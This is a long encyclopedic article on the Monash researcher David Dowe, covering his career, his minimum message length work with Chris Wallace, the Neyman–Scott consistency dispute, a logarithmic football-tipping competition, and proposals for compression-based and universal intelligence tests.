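# David L. Dowe: His Career and His Work on Minimum Message Length and Machine Intelligence

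## Who is David Dowe, and what has his career been?

David L. Dowe is an associate professor in the Faculty of Information Technology at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia, and a member of its machine learning group, according to the university's *Our People*. He works on statistical inference, machine learning and the measurement of intelligence. Most of his research develops or applies minimum message length (MML), a Bayesian method that Chris Wallace and David Boulton first published in 1968. Under MML, the best theory is the one that gives the shortest message stating both the theory and the data encoded using it. In 2010, he and the Spanish computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo proposed a test meant to measure the intelligence of any human, animal or machine.

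### Finding patterns by compressing data

Both lines of work rest on the idea that finding a pattern in data is much the same as compressing the data. A string that repeats "01" five hundred times has 1,000 digits, but anyone who spots the pattern can replace the string with a short instruction to print "01" five hundred times. If the digits instead record 1,000 coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, there will almost certainly be no such shortcut, and a program that prints them will have to contain them more or less digit by digit.

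Kolmogorov complexity measures this difference. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string on a chosen universal computer, meaning one that can run any program. The repeating string has a low Kolmogorov complexity, while that of the coin tosses is close to 1,000 bits. Strings like the coin tosses are far more common. There are 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program prints at most one string. Fewer than one string in a thousand can therefore shrink by more than ten bits, so if someone compresses a set of data substantially, luck is a poor explanation. In *A Brief History of MML*, Wallace (2003) summed up Kolmogorov's view of randomness as "if you can compress it, it ain't random".

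No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity, because nobody can tell in general whether a given program will ever produce any output. MML avoids the problem by comparing statistical theories from a range fixed in advance. The arithmetic starts from a result in information theory: in the best code, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so likely events get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) gives the total cost of a hypothesis h and examples E as

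C(h, E) = C(h) + C(E|h)

where C(h) is the length of the statement of the hypothesis and C(E|h) is the length of the examples for a receiver who already knows the hypothesis.

Suppose a coin lands heads 800 times in 1,000 tosses. Sender and receiver have agreed that "the coin is fair" takes one bit to state, and that "the coin is biased" takes eight, one to say so and seven to give the percentage. If the sender assumes a fair coin, each toss takes one bit and the whole message takes 1,001. If the sender states that heads has an 80% chance, each head takes 0.322 bits and each tail 2.322. The tosses then take about 722 bits and the whole message about 730, so the biased coin gives a much shorter message. With 8 heads in 10 tosses, the proportion is the same, but the fair coin gives the shorter message, at 11 bits against just over 15. The method guards against reading too much into this small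 sample because assuming a bias would save only about three bits on the data and take seven more to state.

### Education and posts

Dowe trained as a mathematician. He received a Bachelor of Science with honours in mathematics from the University of Melbourne in December 1982, a Master of Science in econometrics from the London School of Economics in September 1987, and a doctorate in mathematics from Monash University in December 1991, according to his Monash staff profile. His own publication list, *David Dowe*, gives his thesis title as *Some aspects of program verification and program inversion*. Verification means proving that a program does what its specification requires, and inversion means deriving from one program another that recovers the first program's inputs from its outputs.

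His early publications cover a wide range of subjects. The first on his list is a one-page 1986 note in the *American Mathematical Monthly* on whether Maxwell's equations are logically consistent. By his own account, a 1989 paper on pairs of integers with no common factor brought him two rounds of correspondence from Paul Erdős, one of the most prolific mathematicians of the twentieth century. He also wrote about chess and the Australian share market.

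His jobs in those years are hard to determine. Monash's Centre of Policy Studies issued a discussion paper of his in January 1989. In 1990 Swinburne, another Melbourne institution, issued two of his staff papers and a 50-page course guide to VP-Expert, a program for building expert systems. In *David Dowe's past teaching* (1997), he lists 1989–1991 among his teaching years. Working papers are weak evidence that he held posts at both institutions, and none of these sources establishes a job title or a starting date.

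Dowe's career is better documented from 1992, when his reports began to appear in the series of Monash's Department of Computer Science. The 1995 handbook of Monash University lists "Dr D Dowe" on the academic staff, in a research group with Wallace, Lloyd Allison, Kevin Korb, Graham Farr and Jon Oliver. The group's subjects included machine learning, clustering and the analysis of large biological molecules. In January 1998 the university merged the department with three others to form a School of Computer Science and Software Engineering, according to the Encyclopedia of Australian Science. Monash University's *School of Computer Science and Software Engineering*, a page from the 1999 handbook, lists him in the computing education group, still as "Dr", and gives a colleague the title of associate professor.

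His promotion therefore came after that handbook and before February 2011. By then he was an associate professor with a second affiliation at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, according to his speaker's biography for a Singapore talk, *MML, statistically consistent invariant Bayesian probabilistic inference, database normalisation* (2011). He also described himself there as Wallace's closest collaborator.

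### Teaching, students and conferences

Dowe has been chief examiner at Monash for units on advanced topics in intelligent systems and on customer relationship management and data mining. He has lectured on subjects from data management to human–computer interaction. In 1997 he taught an honours course called Learning and Prediction, and by 2006 he was teaching a fourth-year course on MML. He also sat on the committee of the Australian Informatics Olympiad, a programming contest for school students.

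The students named here come from Dowe's old home page, which covers only the years up to the mid-2000s. His postgraduates included Josh Comley, with Allison as joint or associate supervisor; Lara Kornienko, supervised jointly with David Albrecht; and Peter Tan, with no co-supervisor named. All three had first done honours projects with him. Comley later wrote with Dowe about Bayesian networks, diagrams of how variables depend on one another. By Dowe's account, their 2003 and 2005 papers were the first to use MML for networks that mix discrete and continuous variables. Kornienko worked on an MML version of support vector machines, a standard method for sorting data into classes. Tan worked on decision trees and graphs, and a 2006 paper he wrote with Dowe won the best student paper award at a Mexican conference on artificial intelligence.

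From 2015 onwards, Nader Chmait was first author of several papers with Dowe, David Green and Yuan-Fang Li on the intelligence of artificial agents and groups of agents. Co-authorship does not establish who supervised him.

Dowe also helped run two Melbourne conferences that brought together people working on inference and compression. In August 1996 he was program chair and general chair of Information, Statistics and Induction in Science. By his account, those attending included Wallace, Jorma Rissanen, who had independently developed the closely related minimum description length principle, and Ray Solomonoff. In 1964 Solomonoff had published a theory that predicts future data by running every program able to reproduce the data so far, giving the shortest programs the most weight. The information about Dowe's role in 1996 comes from his own pages, but *At the launch of the MML book* (2005),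 a speech given after Wallace's death, is separate evidence for the meeting. The speaker recalled that early chapters of Wallace's book had circulated there.

The second conference was a memorial to Solomonoff, who died in 2009. The Solomonoff Organising Committee (2011) invited participants to Monash's Clayton campus from 30 November to 2 December 2011. Dowe's biography from February 2011 lists him as the upcoming chair, and he later wrote a 36-page introduction to the proceedings.

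### The football-tipping competition

Dowe's best-known teaching work is probably a competition for predicting Australian Rules football. Entrants give the probability that a team will win, rather than just picking a winner as in an ordinary tipping competition. Their score depends on the probability they gave the winning team.

Oliver suggested the idea in passing. Dowe then found a programmer, Kevin Lentin, and the competition opened in the third or fourth round of the 1995 season with eight entrants, who sent their tips by email. In its history of the competition, Monash University traces the scoring rule to the statistician I. J. Good, who described it in 1952 for events with two possible outcomes. Dowe and N. Krusel had used it on real data in a 1993 study of bushfires and extended it to events with eight outcomes.

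An entrant who gives a team probability p scores 1 + log₂ p bits if the team wins and 1 + log₂(1 − p) if it loses. With a tip of 0.8, the entrant gains 0.678 bits if the team wins and drops 1.322 if it loses. Each score is one bit minus the number of bits needed to encode the result, as in the coin-tossing example, where a head took 0.322 bits to encode and a tail 2.322. A tip of 0.5 scores zero either way. A tip of 1.0 on the losing team scores minus infinity, as the scoring table from Monash University shows, and later correct tips can't raise the entrant's total.

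The scoring uses a logarithm to reward honest tips. Suppose a team has an 80% chance of winning. Over many such matches, an entrant who tips 0.8 averages 0.8 × 0.678 − 0.2 × 1.322, or about 0.28 bits a match. An overconfident tip of 0.95 averages only 0.08 bits, and an overcautious tip of 0.6 averages 0.15. No tip has a higher average than the true probability. Dowe, Farr and colleagues (1996), in *Information-theoretic football tipping*, state the best long-term strategy as minimising the expected Kullback–Leibler distance from the true probabilities. Here, that distance is the average number of bits an entrant loses by tipping something else.

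In a second version, which Dowe devised in 1996, entrants predict the winning margin and give a standard deviation, which measures how far off they expect to be. The score is 9 plus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the entrant's bell curve assigns to the actual margin. With a standard deviation of 40 points, a perfect guess scores about 2.4 bits and a guess 40 points out scores 1.6. With a standard deviation of 10, a perfect guess scores about 4.4 bits, but the same 40-point miss loses more than 7.

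In *Footy tipping for fence sitters* (Monash University, 2016), Dowe said the competition has something for students at every level, from those learning fractions to those doing calculus. It once had prizes for school students, but there have been none since 2006, according to Monash's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The competition was still running in 2026, when Monash posted rankings after round 21.

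### Applied work

Much of Dowe's applied research uses Snob, a program for mixture modelling, which groups unlabelled data by treating them as drawn from several overlapping probability distributions. Dowe and Wallace wrote the version he distributed. One early use was in psychiatry. The Melbourne Family Grief Study, led by D. W. Kissane, produced two papers in the *American Journal of Psychiatry* in 1996, one on how bereaved families saw their own functioning and the other on their grief and psychological health. Dowe co-wrote both and marks them in his publication list as applications of Snob. In 1998 he joined a study of whether children on the autistic spectrum fall into subgroups. The method suits such questions because nobody knows beforehand how many groups there are, and it adds a group only if that shortens the description of the data by more than the length needed to describe the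 group.

Dowe later worked on astronomy. From January 2016 to August 2019, the Australian Research Council and Monash funded a project on new statistical techniques for galactic archaeology, the reconstruction of the Milky Way's history from its stars. J. Lattanzio led it, with Dowe and A. Aleti as chief investigators. All three co-wrote a twelve-author paper published in the *Astrophysical Journal* in December 2019. Dowe was also a chief investigator, but not the leader, on grants for research on youth justice and food webs. He led the two grants closest to MML, one on predicting how emergency patients fare (2008–2010) and the other on rating sports players and teams (2011–2017).

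His recent papers have moved towards mainstream machine learning. In 2024 he and eleven co-authors published a study in *mSystems* on predicting drug resistance in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that often infects hospital patients. They used mass spectra, which record the masses of molecules in a sample and are already collected by clinical laboratories to identify bacteria. A 2025 conference paper, with Dowe as the last of six authors, used a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, to plan routes and schedules together for varying numbers of electric vehicles.

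## What did Dowe and Chris Wallace contribute to minimum message length?

Wallace and his student David Boulton published MML in 1968, and Wallace had worked out most of its theory by 1987, five years before his first papers with Dowe. Dowe extended the method to new kinds of data, mostly with Wallace, and argued that it succeeds where rival methods fail. His main test case was an estimation problem from 1948, and a 2016 paper disputes the conclusions he and Wallace drew from it.

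### How the method began

In his 2003 seminar, Wallace traced the idea to his days as an honours student in physics. A research group had reported that the intensity of certain cosmic rays varied with the Earth's position relative to the stars, a result that chance alone would give only 1% of the time. Wallace noticed that the group would have been just as excited by a peak at any of about twelve times of day, by two peaks a day, or by a yearly cycle. He put the real chance of a false alarm at about one in five, and over the next year the effect disappeared. He concluded that a hypothesis loses plausibility the more precisely someone has to specify it to make it fit.

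Boulton arrived in about 1966 to write a master's thesis on computer circuits, but the project failed within six months. Wallace then gave him a problem a geologist had once raised, which was how to sort sediment samples into natural types. Boulton thought a good classification should compress the data. Wallace wanted a Bayesian analysis that took account of how precisely each class had to be described. They argued for weeks, did the mathematics separately and found they had the same answer. Their program then sorted measurements of seal skulls into six groups. The groups matched the known species fairly well, except that the program merged two species, which zoologists have since combined, and split some others by sex.

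Wallace and Boulton published a general theory, Strict MML, in 1975, and Wallace and the statistician Peter Freeman published a usable approximation in 1987. Dowe's first papers with Wallace, on rules for protein structure and on decision graphs, are dated 1992 in Dowe's publication list. The transcript of the 2003 seminar has one sentence about Dowe, a bracketed insertion: he "pushed the idea along dealing with less usual statistical models". Wallace died in August 2004, and his book on MML came out the next year. According to Grünwald's (2006) *Review of 'Statistical and Inductive Inference by Minimum Message Length'*, it is essentially the manuscript Wallace left. The book's preface gives Dowe a special mention.

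Dowe chronicled Wallace's work in his "Foreword re C. S. Wallace", which fills 38 pages of a 2008 memorial issue of the *Computer Journal*. In *Christopher S. Wallace*, Dowe says that, as far as he knows, the foreword cites every paper Wallace wrote and every thesis he supervised. It also contains new work. In a 2008 mailing-list post, *Chris Wallace (1933-2004), Monash Fellowships*, Dowe pointed to an apparent proof that logarithmic scoring, which his football competition uses, has a unique advantage. A forecaster who gives one of four outcomes a probability of 1/4 loses two bits if it happens, and the loss is the same if the question is split into two successive yes-or-no questions, each with a probability of 1/2. Scoring by counting right and wrong answers lacks this property.

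### The message length

Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a theory after seeing the data as P(theory) × P(data given theory) ÷ P(data). The last term is the same for every theory, so the most probable theory is the one with the largest product of the other two. Taking logarithms turns that product into the length of a two-part message:

message length = −log₂ P(theory) − log₂ P(data given theory)

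Suppose a coin lands heads 80 times in 100 tosses. Under the theory that the coin is fair, encoding the tosses takes 100 bits. Under the theory that heads has a probability of 0.8, it takes about 72 bits, plus roughly 4 to state the bias, or 76 in all. Each bit saved doubles the odds in favour of the theory with the shorter message. If fair and biased coins were equally likely beforehand, a saving of 24 bits makes the odds about 17 million to one in favour of the biased coin.

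The earlier example with 1,000 tosses allowed seven bits to state the bias to the nearest percentage point. Four bits are enough here, because 100 tosses are too few to distinguish a bias of 0.80 from one of 0.79. The 1987 approximation gives the sensible rounding interval as √(12/F), where F is the Fisher information, a measure of how precisely the data determine the parameter. For this coin F is 100 ÷ (0.8 × 0.2), or 625, so the interval is about 0.14 wide. If all biases were equally likely beforehand, naming one such interval takes 2.9 bits. Rounding also adds about 0.7 bits, on average, to the encoding of the tosses, for a total of 3.6 bits.

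Strict MML chooses a list of possible estimates in advance and rounds each possible result to one of them, so that the average message is as short as possible. In 2007, Dowe, Gardner and Oppy gave its solution for 100 coin tosses in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*. The solution has only ten possible estimates, and any count from 67 to 81 heads leads to the estimate 0.74. For 80 heads, the full message takes 76.4 bits, compared with 78.9 if sender and receiver had agreed on a list of all 101 possible proportions. A list that is too short can also lengthen the message. With only 0.25 and 0.75 to choose from, a result of 50 heads would take about 122 bits, compared with about 104 for the ten-estimate list.

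Rounding also removes a difficulty with continuous quantities. The probability that a bias is exactly 0.8 is zero, so Bayesian statisticians often pick the value where the probability density is highest. That peak can move when the same quantity is expressed differently. An analyst might estimate the side of a cube and, from the same data and beliefs, a volume that does not match it. A rounded estimate has a probability rather than just a density, and it stays the same under such changes, a property statisticians call invariance. Wallace and Boulton had established it for Strict MML by 1975, and Dowe spent much effort explaining it. In *MML clustering of multi-state, Poisson, von Mises circular and Gaussian distributions* (2000), Wallace and Dowe complained that many people still confused MML with picking the peak of the density.

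The drawback is computation. Graham Farr and Wallace proved in 2002 that finding the strict solution is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no fast method for it. They found a fast algorithm for coins but none for events with three outcomes. In practice, people mostly use the 1987 approximation, which minimises

−log [h(θ) × p(x|θ) ÷ √F(θ)]

plus a constant. Here h is the prior density of the parameters θ, meaning what someone believes about them beforehand, and p is the probability of the data x.

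### Snob and its new distributions

Snob grew out of the seal-skull program. Its message contains the number of classes, the share of the sample in each class, the parameters of each class and the class of each item. Each item's measurements follow, encoded with the parameters of its class. The program needs only the message's length, so it never writes the message out.

The 1968 version put each item wholly in one class. When classes overlap, this distorts the results, because items from the tail of one class go to its neighbour, and the two classes look narrower and further apart than they are. Wallace and Dowe noted in *Intrinsic classification by MML* (1994) that this method would also merge two bell curves less than 2.5 standard deviations apart, however large the sample. Wallace had already fixed both problems in 1986 by encoding each item using its total probability under all the classes,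 which saves one bit for an item that two classes explain equally well.

Wallace and Dowe widened the range of data that Snob could handle. Earlier versions handled categorical data and measurements that follow a bell curve. By 1994, they had added the Poisson distribution, for counts of events, and were adding the von Mises distribution, for angles. Angles need their own treatment because 359° and 1° are two degrees apart, yet their ordinary average is 180°. Researchers used the Poisson version on word counts in seventeenth-century texts. Wallace and Dowe applied the von Mises version to the angles at which protein chains bend.

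The hard part of modelling angles is estimating how tightly they cluster. In 1993, Wallace and Dowe compared several estimators in simulations. Maximum likelihood, the standard method, picks the parameter values that make the observed data most probable. Dowe and colleagues later reported that it came last or equal last for every sample size, true value and measure of error. MML was usually the best. For bell curves, categories and counts, the two methods give nearly the same estimates.

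In 2000, Snob still assumed that measurements are uncorrelated within a class, though height and weight, for example, usually are correlated. Its search could also stop at a message that no small change would shorten, even if a very different classification would give a shorter one. The 1994 paper therefore advises users to restart the search from many random classifications.

### The Neyman–Scott problem

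The strongest argument for MML over maximum likelihood comes from a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott published in 1948. Dowe (2008) presents it as a problem of measuring people's heights in *Minimum Message Length and Statistically Consistent Invariant (Objective?) Bayesian Probabilistic Inference*. Someone measures many people twice each with the same instrument. Each person has a different height, but the instrument's error has the same variance for every measurement. The task is to estimate all the heights and the variance.

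Suppose the true variance is 4. Maximum likelihood takes the midpoint of each pair of readings as the person's height and averages the squared distances of the readings from their midpoints. The midpoint is never further from the two readings, on average, than the true height is. The difference between two readings has a variance of 8, and each reading lies half that difference from the midpoint, so its squared distance averages a quarter of 8, which is 2. As more people are measured, the estimate converges on 2 instead of 4, because each person adds another unknown height. Maximum likelihood is therefore statistically inconsistent in this problem, since a consistent estimate converges on the true value as data accumulate.

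Dowe and Wallace (1997), in *Resolving the Neyman-Scott problem by Minimum Message Length*, showed that the 1987 approximation gives the right answer. With M people, a standard deviation σ and a total squared distance S from the midpoints, the two methods minimise these quantities, leaving out constants:

maximum likelihood: 2M ln σ + S/(2σ²)

MML: M ln σ + S/(2σ²)

The first is smallest when σ² = S/(2M) and the second when σ² = S/M. Each pair adds 4 to S on average, so the estimates approach 2 and 4. The difference comes from the bits needed to state the heights. When the instrument is less accurate, it makes sense to state the heights less precisely, which takes fewer bits. For each person, this reduction cancels one of the two ln σ terms.

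The example does not prove that a Bayesian method is necessary. Dowe and Wallace acknowledged that a modified form of maximum likelihood, which first averages out the unknown heights, also works. They wanted a related problem where this modification would be impossible. Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, goes further. He attributes the failure to an ill-defined model and shows that ordinary maximum likelihood is consistent once the model is recast.

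Michael Brand made a more damaging objection in *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016). The 1997 result depends on a prior in which all heights are equally likely whatever σ is, and σ has a density proportional to 1/σ. Brand used a scale-free prior, which in effect measures each height in units of σ. Stating a height then takes the same number of bits for every σ, so the saving disappears. The approximation again becomes 2M ln σ + S/(2σ²), which gives the wrong answer, 2. Brand also analysed Strict MML without approximation and found it inconsistent under this prior too.

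Brand's result does not invalidate the 1997 calculation, since the usual approximations remain consistent under Wallace's prior, but it contradicts the broader claim that MML is inherently consistent. Dowe and colleagues had argued for that claim in 2007 by dividing data into pattern and noise. They reasoned that if the first part of the message left out some of the pattern, the second part would still contain it and could be shortened, while any noise in the first part would be redundant. Brand calls such arguments informal, and the counterexample shows that they do not prove the claim.

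In the 2008 foreword, Dowe had blamed poor coding schemes for earlier reported failures of MML. That explanation does not fit Brand's case well, because Strict MML uses the best code for whatever prior it is given. A defender could instead object to the prior, which in the height example implies that people's heights vary more if the ruler is worse, something nobody believes. But then MML's consistency depends on choosing a suitable prior, and the general claim must include that condition.

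### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

In *Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Wallace and Dowe (1999) connected their method to the shortest-program measure of complexity. They treated the two-part message as input to a universal computer. The first part is a program that makes the computer behave like the theory but produces no output. The second part then makes the computer print the data. Any computable theory can therefore be considered, and the choice of computer replaces the prior, since theories with shorter programs on that computer count as more probable. By 2005, this was the most downloaded paper in the history of the *Computer Journal*.

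It appeared in a special issue that also included an article by Jorma Rissanen on minimum description length (MDL), followed by responses and rejoinders. Wallace had known of Rissanen's work since the 1970s. On reading an early article, he thought one crucial term had the wrong sign and wrote to say so. The 1978 version of MDL adds (k/2) log N to the length of the encoded data, where k is the number of parameters and N the sample size. For one parameter and 100 coin tosses, that is 3.3 bits, close to the 3.6 bits that MML gives.

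The disagreement was mainly about priors and what the message should contain. MML requires a stated prior and a message that names one fully specified theory. Some statisticians try to avoid relying on personal beliefs by deriving a prior from the Fisher information. Dowe objects that such priors often do not add up to a finite total, citing Wallace and Dowe's *Refinements of MDL and MML coding* (1999), from the same special issue. In their rejoinder (1999), Wallace and Dowe wrote that Rissanen "appears to have mistaken some technical aspects of MML". They also allowed that conventional statistics might yet solve the problems that coding methods had solved, though perhaps only by restating the same insights in older language.

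### Networks of mixed variables

Dowe's papers with Josh Comley in 2003 and 2005 extended MML beyond Wallace's own models. If all the variables in a Bayesian network are categories, a table of probabilities for each one is enough. But blood pressure, for example, is continuous and might depend on both smoking and age. Comley and Dowe put a decision tree at each variable. The tree for blood pressure could split first on smoking and then on age, and end in a separate bell curve for each group.

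MML suits these networks because it measures every part in bits. Adding a link, splitting a branch or stating a mean more precisely is worthwhile only if it shortens the whole message. Dowe particularly recommends the 2005 chapter in *MML, MDL, Minimum Encoding Length Inference*, his page of links and recommended reading.

### "Bayes not Bust!"

The 2007 paper applied MML to the philosophy of science. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober had argued that the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which needs no prior, was the best formal measure of simplicity, and had used this to argue against Bayesian philosophy. AIC favors the family of curves with the lowest value of −2 log L + 2k, where L is the likelihood of the family's best-fitting member and k is its number of parameters. Dowe and colleagues replied that AIC measures simplicity badly and that MML, a Bayesian method, measures it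 better.

Much of their evidence comes from unpublished simulations by Wallace. In one, repeated 1,000 times, each method chose a polynomial to fit ten noisy points from a wave-shaped curve. The average squared error was 0.19 for MML and 15.8 for AIC. A few very bad fits inflate AIC's average, but its median error was also higher, at 0.80 compared with 0.12 for MML. AIC chose the most complicated polynomial available 154 times, and MML chose it ten times. Ten points are a hard test for AIC because its penalty rests on a large-sample argument, and according to the paper, the methods perform similarly with plenty of data and little noise. Dowe (2010), in *MML, Hybrid Bayesian Network Graphical Models*, describes MML as quite conservative, typically choosing simpler models than its rivals.

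This paper also introduced a comparison based on algebra. When 1,000 points are scattered at random between 0 and 1, the largest gap between neighbours averages about 0.007. Under AIC, a gap of that size counts as evidence that the points avoid that stretch, because fitting the gap improves the score by about 14 and the penalty for the two extra parameters is only 4. Under MML, a gap must be about twice as wide to count as real.

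Forster and Sober also asked how a Bayesian could ever prefer a simpler family of curves. Every quadratic is a cubic whose last coefficient is zero, so the cubic family can't be less probable than the quadratic one. Dowe and colleagues answered that MML compares particular curves, and that stating a cubic takes one more coefficient than stating a quadratic. They conceded that Strict MML in its pure form would not choose a quadratic. It would usually pick a higher-degree curve with some coefficients close to zero, so they changed the first part of the message to name the family as well.

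They also distinguished finding the true source of the data from predicting new data. In the Neyman–Scott example, where the true variance is 4, the Bayesian estimate that minimises expected surprise at new readings converges on 6, because it allows for uncertainty about the heights. Maximum likelihood, which AIC uses when the model is already fixed, gives 2, so AIC finds neither the true variance nor the best one for prediction.

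### Dowe's conjecture

These cases led to the claim most closely tied to Dowe's name. It first appeared in a 1998 paper he wrote with Rohan Baxter, Jon Oliver and Wallace, and the 2007 paper calls it "Dowe's question". In its 2008 form, the claim is that no method outside MML and its close Bayesian relatives is, in general, both invariant and consistent. Dowe added that if a non-Bayesian method does have both properties, it will be far less efficient than MML, needing much more data to get equally close to the truth.

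The conjecture needs the words "in general" because maximum likelihood is invariant and is consistent on many ordinary problems. The hard cases are problems where the number of unknowns grows with the data, as in intelligence testing, where each new person who sits a fixed set of tests adds another unknown ability. Dowe supports the conjecture with examples of this kind on which MML does well and standard methods fail, but he does not prove that every other method must fail somewhere.

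Brand's result raises a different problem. The conjecture assumes that MML is consistent in general, but MML is inconsistent under the scale-free prior. The conjecture could therefore hold only if it were restricted to specified priors.

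## How did Dowe and Hernández-Orallo propose to measure intelligence?

Dowe and Hernández-Orallo proposed to measure intelligence by a subject's average reward over many small computer-generated tasks whose difficulty adjusts to the subject. The idea grew out of two separate attempts in the 1990s to base intelligence tests on compression. In a simplified trial in 2011, a basic learning algorithm scored as well as people, and the researchers concluded that the test was not general enough.

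### Adding compression to the Turing test

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Dowe dates his work on the subject to around the time of his talk "MML and the Turing test" on 27 February 1996. He developed this work with the philosopher Alan Hájek in *A computational extension to the Turing Test* (1997) and in a 1998 conference paper.

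Dowe and Hájek argued that a machine should not only pass the Turing test but also have "a concise, compressed representation of the subject domain" (quoted in Sanghi and Dowe's 2003 paper, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*). Their reason was that intelligence involves inductive learning, which means finding a general theory behind particular observations, and MML treats this as compression. Sanghi and Dowe call inductive learning perhaps the most impressive part of intelligence and the main reason people count Newton and Darwin as great thinkers.

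Suppose a machine can add any two six-digit numbers. It might look up each answer in a table of 810 billion sums, or it might use a short rule for adding digits and carrying. Both methods give the same answers, but only the rule compresses the subject. A judge would have to look inside the machine to tell which method it used on these sums, so the 1998 paper calls the extended test "non-behavioural". A judge could also set problems that require the machine to find a new rule, without looking inside it. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes the proposal in this second way.

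They also say that one purpose was to "completely dismiss" John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagines himself alone in a room, following a program that tells him how to respond to Chinese characters slipped under the door. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker, yet Searle understands no Chinese. He concludes that a program can make a computer appear to understand language but can't make it understand.

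The compression requirement is a good reply if the room contains a giant table of stored answers. For a conversation of ten questions, each chosen from 1,000 possibilities, the table would need 10^30 entries for the last answer alone. The room would fail the extended test, so the judge would not have to credit it with understanding.

But Searle's argument doesn't depend on a table. He could follow a short, elegant program and still not know Chinese. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, his point is that a machine's internal processes are purely syntactic and lack meaning. Shorter rules are just as syntactic, so Dowe and Hájek's reply needs a further premise, that compressing a subject well enough amounts to understanding it, which Searle would deny. The requirement makes the Turing test harder to pass with memorised answers, but it doesn't answer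 his objection.

Even the case of the table is open to dispute. McDermott (2013) argues that such a table could be an "optimized" version of a computational model of the mind. The model and the table would give identical answers, but only the model would meet the compression requirement. Anyone who accepts that result must hold that intelligence depends on both the answers a machine gives and how it produces them.

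Dowe and Hájek also suggested using the judge's job as a test. A machine would have to judge a Turing test correctly, then judge the judges, and so on. Sanghi and Dowe compare these levels to writing a good academic paper, refereeing one and choosing the referees.

Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, relied more heavily on compression, proposing to replace the Turing test with a score for how far a program can compress a standard body of text. Dowe became more cautious, and *Compression and intelligence* (Dowe, Hernández Orallo and Das, 2011) warns against a naive view of "intelligence as compression" that ignores differences between kinds of compression, such as whether a message states its theory separately from the data.

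### The C-test

At about the same time as Dowe and Hájek, and independently of them, Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado built the C-test, which consists of letter series. It looks like part of an ordinary IQ test, but they calculated the difficulty of each series instead of estimating it from people's results. They used Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, so each doubling of the time adds one bit.

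The series a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the next letter is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x is harder, with a complexity of 12. The letters in odd positions go backwards through the alphabet (a, z, y, x) and those in even positions go forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

Series questions are often ambiguous because more than one rule can fit the letters shown. The C-test used only series in which one rule accounted for every letter and was clearly simpler than any alternative.

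People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on a standard IQ test. But in 2003 Sanghi and Dowe's program scored reasonably well on IQ tests, which suggested that specialised software could do well on the C-test without being generally intelligent. The C-test also measured only prediction, so subjects never had to plan or deal with the consequences of their choices.

### Universal intelligence

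In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter included planning in their definition of intelligence. In their definition, an agent performs a task, called an environment, that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's examples, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button.

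Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π, U) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computable environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ on a universal computer U, and V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, which cannot exceed 1.

Suppose a robot plays the ball game, and a correct press earns 1/2 on the first turn, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on. A perfect robot scores 1. A robot that always presses the first button is right a third of the time, so its expected score is 1/3. If the shortest program for this game took 20 bits, the game would add about a millionth to even the perfect robot's universal intelligence.

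Hernández-Orallo and Dowe agreed with much of this approach, but they pointed out that nobody can use the definition as a test. It contains two infinite sums, one over all environments and one over all the turns in each. It also uses Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable. The result depends on the choice of universal computer too, because an environment may need a longer program on one machine than on another.

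Another problem is that a genius who was careless with very simple tasks would score badly, because the simplest environments carry most of the weight. Environments of complexity 1 receive about half the total, those of complexity 2 about a quarter, and so on. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe estimate that some 16 environments with a complexity of 4 or less carry about 95% of the weight. In their slides, also titled *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010), they put the share of the 256 environments up to complexity 8 at 99.6%.

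Using only complex environments would not solve this. A long program doesn't guarantee a hard task, because the agent may never reach the difficult part. If reaching it takes one particular sequence of ten left-or-right choices, an agent choosing at random has one chance in 1,024 of getting there. Bill Hibbard had suggested excluding environments below a minimum complexity. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe replied that there was no clear way to set the minimum and that weak subjects need the simple tasks.

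### Turning the definition into a test

Their own first change was to exclude environments in which the subject's actions make no difference, such as one that always gives the same reward. They required every environment to be reward-sensitive, meaning that from any point, at least two courses of action must lead to different total rewards within a fixed number of turns. The subject may go through a wrong door that locks behind it for good, but its actions on the other side must still affect its reward. Draughts fails this condition because a player can reach a position where every move loses. It could pass if losing after 45 moves scored better than losing after 25.

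They also required environments to be balanced, meaning that rewards range from −1 to 1 and a subject that acts at random averages zero. In their example, pressing the button for the cell with the white ball earns 1, pressing the one for the cell with the black ball earns −1, and pressing the one for an empty cell earns 0. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, so always pressing the first button averages 0.5, always pressing either of the others averages −0.25, and pressing at random averages zero. Because environments are balanced and rewards are averaged rather than totalled, a fast subject gains nothing by making more random guesses. For an ape, a negative reward could mean getting no fruit rather than being punished.

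However, a subject could exploit averaging by guessing until its average reward was positive and then stopping. To prevent this, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed counting fewer of the rewards the longer the subject sits idle at the end. If it makes ten moves in the first six seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first reward counts.

To replace Kolmogorov complexity, they defined a computable measure, Ktmax. It is the smallest value, over all programs for the environment, of

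program length + log₂(slowest response time)

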